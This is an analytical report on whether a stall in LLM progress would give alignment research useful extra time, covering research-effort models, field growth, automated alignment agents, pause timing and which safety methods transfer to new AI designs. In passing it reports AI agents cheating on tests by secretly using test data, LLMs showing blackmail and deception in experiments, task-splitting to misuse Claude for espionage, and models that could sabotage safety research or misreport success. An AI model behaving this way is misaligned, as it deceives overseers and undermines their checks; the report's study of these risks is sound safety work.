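A field with one leader takes 30 years on average, one with four takes 18, and one with nine takes 14. No single approach gets faster, but a field with more leaders is more likely to include a short route. The gains shrink as leaders are added, because the average can't fall below ten years. They also shrink if the approaches aren't independent, for example because everyone read the same papers, and they disappear if the only approach that works is one nobody can think of yet.

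Leaders also have to know when to abandon an approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. When an approach fails, the person can't tell whether the approach is bad or the problem is hard. An alignment researcher ten years into a program faces the same uncertainty, and extra years help only if the approach was worth continuing.

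### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model in which solving a problem depends on the total work put into it, not on how much time passes. A problem has some difficulty D, measured in money or person-years, and people solve it once they have put in that much work. They don't know D, even to the nearest factor of ten. By this he means that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

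The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to treat every doubling of difficulty as equally likely, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

The returns are therefore logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If aligning AGI might take anywhere from 100 to 1 million person-years, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points.

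If a field has worked for ten years at a constant size, five more years raise its total work from 10 units to 15, where a unit is one year's work at the field's starting size. That is a little over half a doubling, and it raises the chance of success by about 4 percentage points. Another five years would add only 3. If the field instead grows by 20% a year, the same five years raise its total work from 26 units to 72, which is almost one and a half doublings and adds 11 points.

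| What happens to the field | Total work after 10 years | Total work after 15 years | Added chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 10 | 15 | 4 points |
| Grows 20% a year throughout | 26 | 72 | 11 points |
| Grows 20% a year, then stays level after year 10 | 26 | 52 | 7.5 points |
| Grows 20% a year, then halves after year 10 | 26 | 39 | 4 points |

These chances are judged from the start. If the problem is still unsolved after ten years, it was probably not an easy one, and the chance of solving it in the next five years is somewhat higher than the chance given to those years at the start. For example, a field that had a 20% chance of success in its first ten years and did not succeed would have a 14% chance in the next five if it kept growing.

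Each extra year of delay adds less than the one before if the field stays the same size, but if the field keeps growing by 20% a year, the growing amount of work makes every year add about 2 points. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked five researchers how much more work the safety problem would receive in total if AI came 20 to 70 years later than if it came within 20 years. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. At 7.5 points per doubling, a tenfold increase would add 25 points and a 1.4-fold increase less than 4.

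In Cotton-Barratt's model, a stall is one of several ways to get more research done. For example, a field of constant size that hired 50% more people at the start would achieve as much in ten years as it otherwise would in fifteen. In Soares's model, the same hiring would achieve nothing once the field had enough people for the parallel work, so a stall would be close to irreplaceable.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Cotton-Barratt notes that his approximation fails when a problem has a large, predictable part that people must finish before they can succeed. A 25-year chain of research is such a part. He also argues that a field with many varied problems will produce approximately logarithmic returns in practice as well as in expectation. This argument fails near the beginning and end of a field, and when one discovery matters far more than all the rest. Alignment may well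 be near its beginning, and it may depend on one discovery.

### How fast the field is growing

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, according to a rough count of staff at organizations devoted to it. That number has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. The count leaves out many academics and company researchers who do similar work but don't call it AI safety. Fellowship programs expect to train another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though not all of them will find jobs in the field.

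The number of published papers has grown much faster than the number of researchers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers at leading conferences on machine learning and AI ethics. They rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, roughly doubling every year. Part of the increase probably comes from researchers who moved over from neighboring topics or publish more papers each, so the number of researchers is a better guide to how much extra thinking is being done.

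Much of this work is aimed at something nearer than AGI. In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that most people in AI safety are not trying to make superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions, and could list only a few groups that are. A reply to *PSA* also counted work on aligning today's systems, because those techniques are likely to stay important for stronger ones, but still put "direct alignment work" at only a few hundred people.

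Assuming steady growth of 21% a year to 600 people in 2025, the field had done about 3,500 person-years of work by the end of that year, far more than the 1,000 in Soares's model. But Soares also suggests that only a tenth of researchers might be doing the right work, and only half the time. The 900 person-years of parallel work would then take 18,000 actual person-years. At the current growth rate, the field would reach that total around 2034. After that, extra years would help only with the serial work.

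*How hard a problem is alignment?* arrives at similar numbers by comparing alignment with earlier engineering efforts. Its author thinks AI safety is harder than making steam engines safe, probably easier than the Apollo program, and perhaps 10 to 20% done. If that is a share of the person-years needed, the total is five to ten times the work done so far, which the field would reach 8 to 12 years from 2025 at 21% growth. The author wants to more than double the growth rate and, if possible, gain more time. Doubling the rate to 42% would cut the wait to about 6 to 8 years, which would help about as much as a delay of two to four years.

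A stall might slow the growth that makes delay so valuable. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that the field's major donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies. He asks how likely those companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves. If LLMs visibly failed, the field could lose both donors and recruits. If it shrank by half, five extra years would be worth no more than they are to a field that never grew (see the last row of the table above). A stall in which LLMs kept earning money would do less damage to the field's budget.

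### AI systems that do alignment research

All these figures count only human researchers, but AI systems now do some of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test at Anthropic of AI agents that invent and try out training methods. The agents worked on ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

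The agents' methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to design a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

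The comparison favors the agents because the humans had to submit one idea without seeing any results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and they also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using data from the tests. Even so, a price difference this large could change how much research a year produces. If an hour of an agent's work were as good as an hour of a person's, the same budget would buy 37 times as much research. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a field of constant size would need 37 years to match one year of research at that rate.

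However, the agents' task was unusually convenient because someone had already decided what to measure. They did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. By contrast, *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that when agents had to create new tests, people still played "a pivotal role", especially in coming up with ideas. Both results would make sense if agents are good at improving a score but weaker at deciding which score matters. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents could not reliably locate where an AI had cheated on its task, which anyone supervising automated research would need to do.

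Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this weakness matters so much for alignment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. For example, writing code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the experiment implies about a future AI is fuzzy. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is wrong in a consistent direction, so an AI trained on human approval learns to make mistakes that people don't notice. Researchers can't correct these mistakes through the usual trial and error, because a trial would mean releasing a dangerous system.

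Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make shared blind spots a worse problem, because copies of one AI have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. A field with thousands of agents could therefore spend a ten-year delay producing a huge and convincing body of research that was wrong about the main question. Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out this danger because it assumes that people recognize a solution when they have one.

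The remedy they discuss is scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI work that people can't check directly. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic versions have worked better than he expected, but that less effort has gone into developing the methods than he had hoped. Extra years would help here, since the obstacle seems to be neglect more than a lack of ideas.

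Automating research makes the length of a delay a worse measure of alignment progress. How much LLMs would help during a stall depends on what they lack, as it does in the search for a successor. If they lack only physical understanding, a few years might bring more alignment research than people alone could produce in decades. If they lack originality and judgment, they would soon finish the crisp work, and the fuzzy work would proceed at human speed, which is the situation Soares describes.

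### Bostrom's phases

Researchers might also learn most of what they need only once they have an AGI to examine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models this possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy. Researchers can study earlier systems and develop theories, but they don't know which design will matter, so the risk falls at a moderate pace. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely. Researchers can then study the AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as they solve the easiest problems.

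| Period | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk left at the end, as a share of risk at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 36% to 77% for 5 to 20 years at 5%; 12% to 59% at 10% |
| Phase 2a: burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Phase 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 75% |
| Phase 2c: moderate progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 77% or 59% |
| Phase 2d: slow progress | no end | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

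Bostrom then asks how long the pause should be, considering only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of disaster, but more people die of other causes before superintelligence arrives. He also discounts future years by 3% a year and gives each added year of a very long life somewhat less weight.

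The next table gives the resulting pauses from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a column for each level of risk at the start of Phase 1. With a starting risk of 1%, the best choice is always to deploy at once.

| Phase 1, and yearly cut in risk in Phases 1 and 2c | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
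| None, 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years, 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 5 years, 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 years, 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 years, 10% | no pause | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
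| 20 years, 5% | no pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, 10% | no pause | no pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same few answers recur because progress slows abruptly at the end of each period, which makes it a natural time to stop waiting. The burst ends after 3.6 months, the fast progress after 1.3 years and the moderate progress after 6.3 years.

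If the decision-maker could also shorten Phase 1, Bostrom's model would usually favor doing so. With a starting risk of 50%, a ten-year Phase 1 and the 5% rate, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and deploy 8.7 years earlier than planned. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By that standard, a stall would usually be bad because more people would die before they could benefit from superintelligence. This doesn't mean that a stall would make AGI more dangerous, since Bostrom assumes that the risk falls in every year of Phase 1.

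We can use his rates to estimate risk without considering the optimal pause. The table below starts from a 50% risk and uses the 5% rate for Phase 1.

| Years until AGI | Risk if deployed at once | Risk after a 1.3-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

A stall that moved AGI from year 5 to year 10 would cut the risk by about a quarter, with or without a pause. The pause would cut it by almost half. Getting AGI in five years and pausing would be considerably safer than getting it in ten without a pause, and nearly as safe as getting it in 20 without one. At these rates, 1.3 years with the real system would reduce the risk as much as almost 13 years of waiting for it. At the 10% rate, they would reduce it as much as about six years of waiting.

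A stall lengthens Phase 1, but whoever finds the missing ability can still choose not to pause in Phase 2. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on his numbers, and he has no data on how fast safety improves once an AGI exists, because no AGI exists yet. The comparison between the phases still holds for a wide range of rates of safety progress, as long as studying the real system is much more productive than preparing for it.

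### How much time would remain at the end

Soares replies that there may be hardly any time left at the end, when some people expect most of the progress to come. He argues that several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, that researchers publish their most important ideas until it is too late to keep them secret, and that companies are bad at preventing theft. He adds that people excited about a new system will persuade themselves that it's safe to continue. He expects "a handful of years if we're lucky" between the first rudimentary AGI and the point at which alignment has to work.

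He grants that many more people would work on alignment once they had a misaligned mind to study. This is his clearest example of parallel research, because many people can examine such a mind at once. But they would be adding person-years when the field needed years of serial work. The burst Bostrom describes could therefore happen and still leave the problem unsolved, if the remaining work depended on a chain of ideas that nobody had started early enough.

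Experience with LLMs gives some support to Bostrom. *How hard a problem is alignment?* is less pessimistic than its author was five years ago, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and the progress in aligning them. Researchers could not have learned most of that before LLMs existed. This is evidence that access to a real system helps a great deal, but researchers have had years to study LLMs and might not have that long with an AGI.

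Bostrom is closer to Soares on the length of the pause than his tables suggest. He thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, and he observes that today's leader is ahead by only "a small number of months". That lead might be just enough to complete Phase 2a, which lasts 3.6 months and cuts the risk by 30%. A stall before AGI, when he assumes progress is slower, would have to last seven years to cut the risk by the same amount.

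## How much of today's alignment work would still apply to a different kind of AI?

Most alignment researchers now study LLMs, but in a stall, a different kind of AI reaches AGI. A year of alignment research is therefore unlikely to be as useful for that AI as it would be for LLMs, although the estimates so far treat the two as equal. The value of a delay depends on the transferable share, the fraction of the value of existing alignment work that would remain under a successor paradigm. If the share is close to one, researchers can use every year of the delay, but if it's close to zero, they have to start again when the successor appears.

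### Preparing for something far away

In 2014 Ord used the term "nearsightedness" for the general problem that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might learn afterward that another danger mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research on a distant risk has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

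Probably more than a tenth of today's alignment work would transfer, because Ord's figure also covers mistakes unrelated to a change of paradigm, such as choosing the wrong risk. But a stall would put researchers back in roughly the position he was describing. When he wrote, experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050, and nobody knew what it would look like.

Ord still saw reasons to start early. Money, political influence and committed supporters keep their value because people can redirect them once they see the danger clearly. He guessed that an hour of early movement-building could produce a hundred hours of work later. Early technical research could also help indirectly, by giving the subject enough academic credibility to attract more researchers.

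Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist who works on language, raised a similar worry about AI methods in 2018. He used the example of New York in the 1890s, where more than 100,000 horses carried people and freight. Their manure spread disease, and a planner of the time would reasonably have looked for better ways to remove it. Cars made that problem irrelevant. Collisions remained a problem, but cars needed different solutions, such as airbags, from those used for runaway horses. Safety researchers can likewise waste effort by studying a problem that will disappear, or by solving a lasting problem in a way that works only for the current technology.

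Gauthier listed features of machine learning that he expected to be mostly obsolete within decades, including training a system before deploying it, learning by small adjustments to a network's numbers, and reinforcement learning. Eight years later, all three still apply to LLMs. He also suspected that the problem of specifying rewards depended on such features, and that problem has also persisted so far. The racing agent that collected points without finishing predates ChatGPT, and the Claude agents that Chen and colleagues caught using test data had much the same fault. But both systems learned from rewards, so this shows only that the problem survived a change of design among systems trained with rewards.

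The horse comparison also leaves out rules that carried over to cars. People kept to one side of the road before cars existed, and drivers still do. If alignment has rules that general, researchers could find them by studying language models, even if AGI turns out to be a different kind of system.

### What happened to MIRI's research

AI safety has already gone through one paradigm change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, began working on alignment around 2003, long before deep learning became the dominant approach to AI. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI spent about 2006 to 2012 building a community, then focused from 2013 on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal AI should reason and decide.

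One part of this theory, highly reliable agent design, dealt with questions that existing theories of rationality leave open. For example, how should a program assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it could prove only with more computing time? How can it trust a more powerful version of itself whose reasoning it can't simulate? MIRI hoped good answers would eventually combine into a complete description of an AI that pursues a goal, so that its builders would understand what they were building.

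Daniel Dewey, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed this research in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying, but he had found no case where a complete description of this kind had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping to align advanced AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered the figure to about 10% after allowing for other research.

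LLMs turned out to fit the theory poorly. In work on ideal agents, the decision procedure was often separate from the system's knowledge of the world and simple enough for a person to understand. In an LLM, training mixes the two in one huge network, and larger models don't become easier to describe. MIRI started a more engineering-heavy program in 2017, and in 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed". By 2023 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities.

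On a pessimistic reading, MIRI spent years on theory that contributed little to the AI that arrived. Some people go further and say that alignment researchers would have gained nothing if LLMs had come later, because they could not usefully prepare until LLMs existed. By the same logic, nobody could usefully prepare during a stall until the successor to LLMs appeared, and none of today's alignment work would transfer to it.

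Defenders of agent foundations compare it to the physics a student learns long before designing a rocket, and say it was never meant as a blueprint. They say MIRI gave it up because progress was too slow given how quickly LLMs were advancing. MIRI had also begun to study machine learning directly. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) presents MIRI's research agenda for advanced versions of the systems of its day, and lists problems such as the difficulty of imitating human behavior and actions that are hard to evaluate. Evaluating such actions is now the central problem of scalable oversight. Dewey also noted that academic researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as how to specify human values and how to make an AI accept correction.

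Both readings are partly right. MIRI's formal results have had little use in aligning LLMs, but several of the problems it described are still central, and so is the community it helped to build. If LLMs stalled and the same pattern held, researchers would keep much of their understanding of what can go wrong, but many of their methods for preventing it would no longer apply. One organization's history isn't enough to estimate what share of today's work would transfer, and MIRI's theory was less closely tied to the AI systems of its time than today's experiments are to LLMs.

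### Can LLMs teach researchers about something else?

Researchers can't yet run experiments on a successor to LLMs, so in practice they can either study LLMs or work on theory. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the LLMs of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven would have focused on LLMs regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because LLMs are available to study. These two compared the situation to that of a person who is more likely to get heart disease than to be hit by a truck, but should still watch the truck coming down the road.

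The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) that findings about LLMs are a poor guide to the danger from AGI. The classic worries concern systems that, like people, can pursue goals in the real world and plot in secret. Ruthenis thought LLMs were not such systems and were safe for the same reason they would never become AGI. He feared that a developer would reach a correct conclusion about LLMs, make a seemingly small change that removed their limitation, and forget that the conclusion no longer held.

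That warning applies directly to a stall, because a stall ends when somebody removes such a limitation. But Ruthenis's description of LLMs is out of date. He predicted that they would not make outstanding scientific discoveries on their own, and LLMs have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. He also treated hidden plotting as something LLMs don't do, but Transformer reports that experiments designed to bring out misbehavior have found blackmail, deception and cheating. If LLMs can already do some of the dangerous things described in the classic arguments, studying them gives some evidence about those arguments.

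A reviewer of Ruthenis's post made the related objection that a network trained to predict what goal-directed people write may itself learn to pursue goals. But the reviewer agreed that success with current models doesn't show that alignment is easy. The theories that predict catastrophe from much stronger AI also predict that today's models will be fairly manageable, because those models rarely face decisions in which a single mistake would be disastrous.

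In 2026 a researcher planning to work on LLM alignment asked on the Alignment Forum whether the work would matter if the first AI capable of taking over was not an LLM, and answered with a qualified yes. Some methods would apply directly to the new system. The researcher thought that most recent LLM experiments could also be repeated on it, apart from those that rely on reading a model's reasoning. For instance, researchers could train the system to have a hidden goal and see whether a team of auditors can find the goal, or let it cheat at a task and see whether it then misbehaves elsewhere. Aligned LLMs could also help to build and supervise the new system.

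This case is strongest for systems close to LLMs. The post's examples of non-LLMs include a language model that keeps learning by updating a memory bank, which would not count as a stall in this report. The post also assumes that people can train the new AI to do specific things and that it is not wildly superhuman. Where an experiment can be repeated on the new system, researchers would already know how to run it, but they would still need time to do so because the result may differ.

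John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more skeptical that such progress accumulates. He thinks a field usually has a hard central problem, and that until someone solves it, work on smaller problems within the existing paradigm is unlikely to help with the next paradigm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess advance mostly through small improvements that people can combine. He said that even large changes to network design tend to reuse most of the old components.

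A stall in capabilities would fit Wentworth's case by definition, because LLMs would lack something that tinkering had not supplied. The same need not be true of alignment. For example, the missing idea might let a system learn on the job without much changing the problem of supervising it. Wentworth looks for principles simple enough to still apply when the details change. His example is Emmy Noether's theorem that symmetries in the laws of physics imply conserved quantities. Her original proof for classical mechanics did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle holds in both.

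### Training a model to behave well

These disagreements are easier to judge for particular methods, because the methods depend on LLMs to very different degrees.

To train a model on human feedback, developers ask people to compare its answers, train a second network to predict their preferences, and use that network's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The procedure doesn't need language. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But an LLM has an advantage over the robot because it has already learned from human writing what people mean by ideas like rudeness or harm, so raters mostly have to show it which of those ideas should guide its behavior. A successor to LLMs that lacked those ideas would probably need far more feedback, and it might learn only what makes raters approve, so developers would have less reason to trust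 the results.

Training an AI to follow written principles depends even more on human text. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, and as Transformer points out, the model must understand "helpful" and "harmful" before the document can guide it. Researchers once doubted that any AI would understand such ideas. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system that learned that way. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, says that pretraining on human data produced models that understand human values "fairly innately".

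If the successor learned like AlphaGo Zero, it would not understand a constitution. Developers could still give the document to an LLM and have it grade the successor's behavior. The successor would then learn from that feedback, and it could satisfy the grader without understanding the principles.

*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* also points out that LLMs can speak, and have absorbed human knowledge and values, long before they are capable enough to take over, so developers can talk to them during training and ask for their help. Many alignment methods implicitly depend on this order. If a successor became good at acting in the world before it learned language, there would be no period in which those methods work, even if it eventually spoke as well as Claude.

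Honesty training also needs a system that can describe its own conduct. In one version, developers train a model to confess any rules it broke when it finishes its work. This could work for a different AI that used language throughout its thinking. It would be much less reliable for an AI that combined a language model with a separate planning system, because the language model could give fluent and sincere explanations without access to the planner's real reasons.

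### Looking inside

Developers read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, to look for signs of deception or cheating. This requires the model to reason in words that people can see, so it won't work on systems that don't use natural language, as Grace Kind notes in *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025). The method could also become useless even if language models don't stall. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Greenblatt suggested that transformative models might need to reason in a more abstract form than words. Some general techniques would transfer to a different kind of AI, such as rerunning part of a system's reasoning to see whether the outcome changes, but almost none of the direct value of reading a chain of thought would.

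Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal activity. It doesn't need the network to write down its reasoning, so it has a better chance of transferring to a different kind of AI, and researchers have run experiments to test whether it does.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three techniques developed for transformers on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. A transformer can use every earlier word directly when it predicts the next one, while a recurrent network keeps a compressed summary, its "state", which it updates with each word.

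The first technique was steering, in which researchers measure the average difference in a network's internal activity between examples that show a behavior and examples that don't. They then add that difference to the network's activity as it runs, to strengthen or weaken the behavior. In a version of Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviors, including flattery, in both networks. Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent networks by changing the compressed state, which transformers don't have, but combining the two kinds of steering added only a little.

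A second tool, the tuned lens, shows which next word a network would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation. It worked on the recurrent networks much as it does on transformers, and the predictions improved with each layer.

The third experiment is the most relevant to alignment because it tested whether researchers can recover correct answers from inside a model that gives wrong ones. The team trained versions of Mamba to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and wrongly when "Bob" did. They then trained probes, simple programs that read a network's internal activity, on easy questions containing "Alice" and tested them on hard questions containing "Bob". The probes scored above 70%, where guessing would score 50% and perfect detection 100%. The network had kept information about the correct answers even when it answered wrongly, and a tool developed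 for transformers could recover much of that information.

These results show that interpretability tools can still work when the architecture changes, but a change of paradigm would be larger. Mamba and RWKV learned to predict text, as transformers do, and a chatbot built on either would still be an LLM. The experiment can't show whether the same tools would work on a system that learned from video or by trial and error.

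*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence. Researchers have adapted steering, the tuned lens and methods for editing a model's knowledge to some other designs, including models that handle both images and text, with varying success. Other designs also cause new difficulties. Interpretability researchers often judge a model's behavior by the next word it predicts, for example whether its answer to a malicious request begins with "yes" or "no". That doesn't work directly for diffusion language models, which produce many words at once and refine them over several rounds.

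Even changes within the transformer family can make interpretability research harder. Many recent LLMs divide parts of the network into "experts", sometimes 256 or more, and send each input to only a few of them. When researchers alter the activity at one point in the network to see what it does, they may also change which experts the model uses later. This makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the alteration from the effect of switching experts.

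Interpretability research has already carried over once from one kind of AI system to a quite different one. Much of the work on "circuits", the groups of connected parts that carry out a particular calculation, began with networks that classify images. The tuned lens also drew on earlier work with image classifiers. Researchers had to develop new versions for language models, but they could build on the earlier work.

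One hopeful explanation is that different neural networks trained on data about the same world come to represent it in similar ways. If so, researchers might translate a successor's internal activity into concepts they have already found in LLMs. This hypothesis is more plausible for another neural network than for a program that manipulates explicit symbols. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, three of the four experts who discussed the question agreed, and the AI researcher David Krueger gave a 60 to 80% chance that human-level AI will be built mainly from deep learning.

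How well the tools transfer also matters less if they do little for safety. Barez and colleagues say that the assumption that understanding models makes them safer is "largely untested". A tool that worked equally well on every kind of AI but never changed what developers did would add nothing to the share of alignment work that transfers.

### Tests and supervision from outside

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a system can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. They depend on the system's behavior rather than its design, so developers could reuse many of the tasks, the scoring and the software on a different kind of AI. If the new system broke into the network, that would demonstrate the ability much as it would for an LLM. A failure would be harder to interpret, because developers have spent years learning how to get the best performance out of LLMs and might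 miss an unfamiliar system's abilities by testing it the wrong way.

Tests of a system's inclinations are less likely to transfer. Questions that reliably identify flattery in LLMs might predict nothing about a different AI, because the link between its answers and its later behavior could differ. Evaluators would have to establish that link again before trusting a good score.

In scalable oversight, LLMs could supervise a different kind of AI even after it had surpassed them. A stall would give developers years to make LLMs more trustworthy and to learn where their judgment fails. Some related safeguards, such as restricting what an AI can access or having a trusted model review its actions, could be applied to any AI that runs on a computer.

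How well LLMs could supervise a successor would depend on why they had stalled. A model that understands the physical world poorly could check a successor's code but might not notice that a proposed experiment was dangerous. A model with poor judgment would supervise almost any open-ended work poorly. LLMs would be least able to supervise the successor's use of whatever ability they lacked.

Kind also points out that a system built out of safe models isn't necessarily safe. Attackers have used Claude for cyber espionage by dividing the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. A misaligned successor could use well-behaved LLMs in the same way, and none of them would see enough of the plan to object.

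Alignment work on LLMs could matter most if LLMs help design their replacement. A misaligned model might sabotage the safety research or influence the new system's goals. Even an aligned model could do damage by reporting success without properly checking the result. Research that makes LLMs honest about the limits of their own work would therefore help with any kind of successor they helped build.

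Wentworth warns against relying too much on AI assistants. They might produce alignment research that convinces their users but fails when the paradigm changes, and people who don't know what carries over won't notice. Greenblatt doesn't think people would need to judge every piece of research, because they could hand the work over once they had checked the AI's judgment in other areas. That might be reasonable if the AI has good judgment generally, but it's a poor plan if language models have stalled because they lack judgment.

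### Theory, people and institutions

The theory of agents is the one kind of work that might gain value from a stall. It doesn't rely on any property of LLMs, and Dewey wrote that much of his remaining confidence in it came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the systems of the day. A successor with an explicit model of the world and a separate planner would be closer to the agents that MIRI studied. But Dewey gave the theory only a 10% chance of making a significant difference, and even if a stall doubled that, it probably wouldn't make one.

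People's skills would probably carry over best, as we would expect from Ord's argument. A researcher who has learned to design a fair test for deception, or to notice when a result depends on the wording of a question, can use those skills on another system. An organization that knows how to run safety tests before a release can also apply that knowledge. These skills would still need updating, and experience can mislead. A generation of researchers trained entirely on LLMs might expect the successor to explain itself in English and take too long to notice that it doesn't. Soares's point about new generations applies here, since the people best placed to understand a new kind of AI may be those least committed to the old kind.

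### Counting the useful years

The share of alignment work that would transfer to a different kind of AI affects the value of a delay. As an illustration, suppose alignment researchers put in the same effort every year and LLMs would reach AGI in ten years if they didn't stall. Without a stall, all ten years of work on LLMs would count fully.

Now suppose that LLMs stall and AGI arrives nine years later, in year 19. Nine years is the median wait that *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives for an advance as big as the transformer. Researchers recognize the successor only in the last three years, so they spend the first 16 working on LLMs. If s is the transferable share, their useful preparation is

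16s + 3 years.

With s = 0.3, this comes to 7.8 years. The world has waited almost twice as long for AGI but is less prepared for it than if LLMs had succeeded. The two cases are equal when 16s + 3 = 10, so s is about 0.44.

The loss comes from the change of paradigm, not the delay. If the successor had arrived in year 10, with no delay, researchers would have had seven years of LLM work and three years with the new system, equivalent to 5.1 years of preparation. The change of paradigm therefore removes 4.9 years of preparation, and the nine-year delay restores 2.7 of them. If AGI needs a new paradigm anyway, a later arrival is still better in this model, but each extra year spent on LLMs adds less than four months of useful preparation.

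The share needed to break even depends on the length of the delay and on how early researchers recognize the successor.

| Successor recognized | 5-year delay | 9-year delay | 14-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year before AGI | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 years before AGI | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5 years before AGI | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Nobody has measured how much of today's alignment work would carry over. If the successor is a neural network that learned partly from human writing, half might plausibly carry over, since the tests, the supervision methods, much of the interpretability work and most of the researchers' skills would still be useful. In the nine-year example, that gives 11 years of preparation, slightly more than without a stall. If the successor learned mostly by trial and error and acquired language late, a fifth seems a more reasonable guess, which gives 6.2 years. Both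 fractions are rough judgments, but they suggest that a stall of this length could leave the world either a little better prepared or considerably worse prepared than if LLMs had succeeded.

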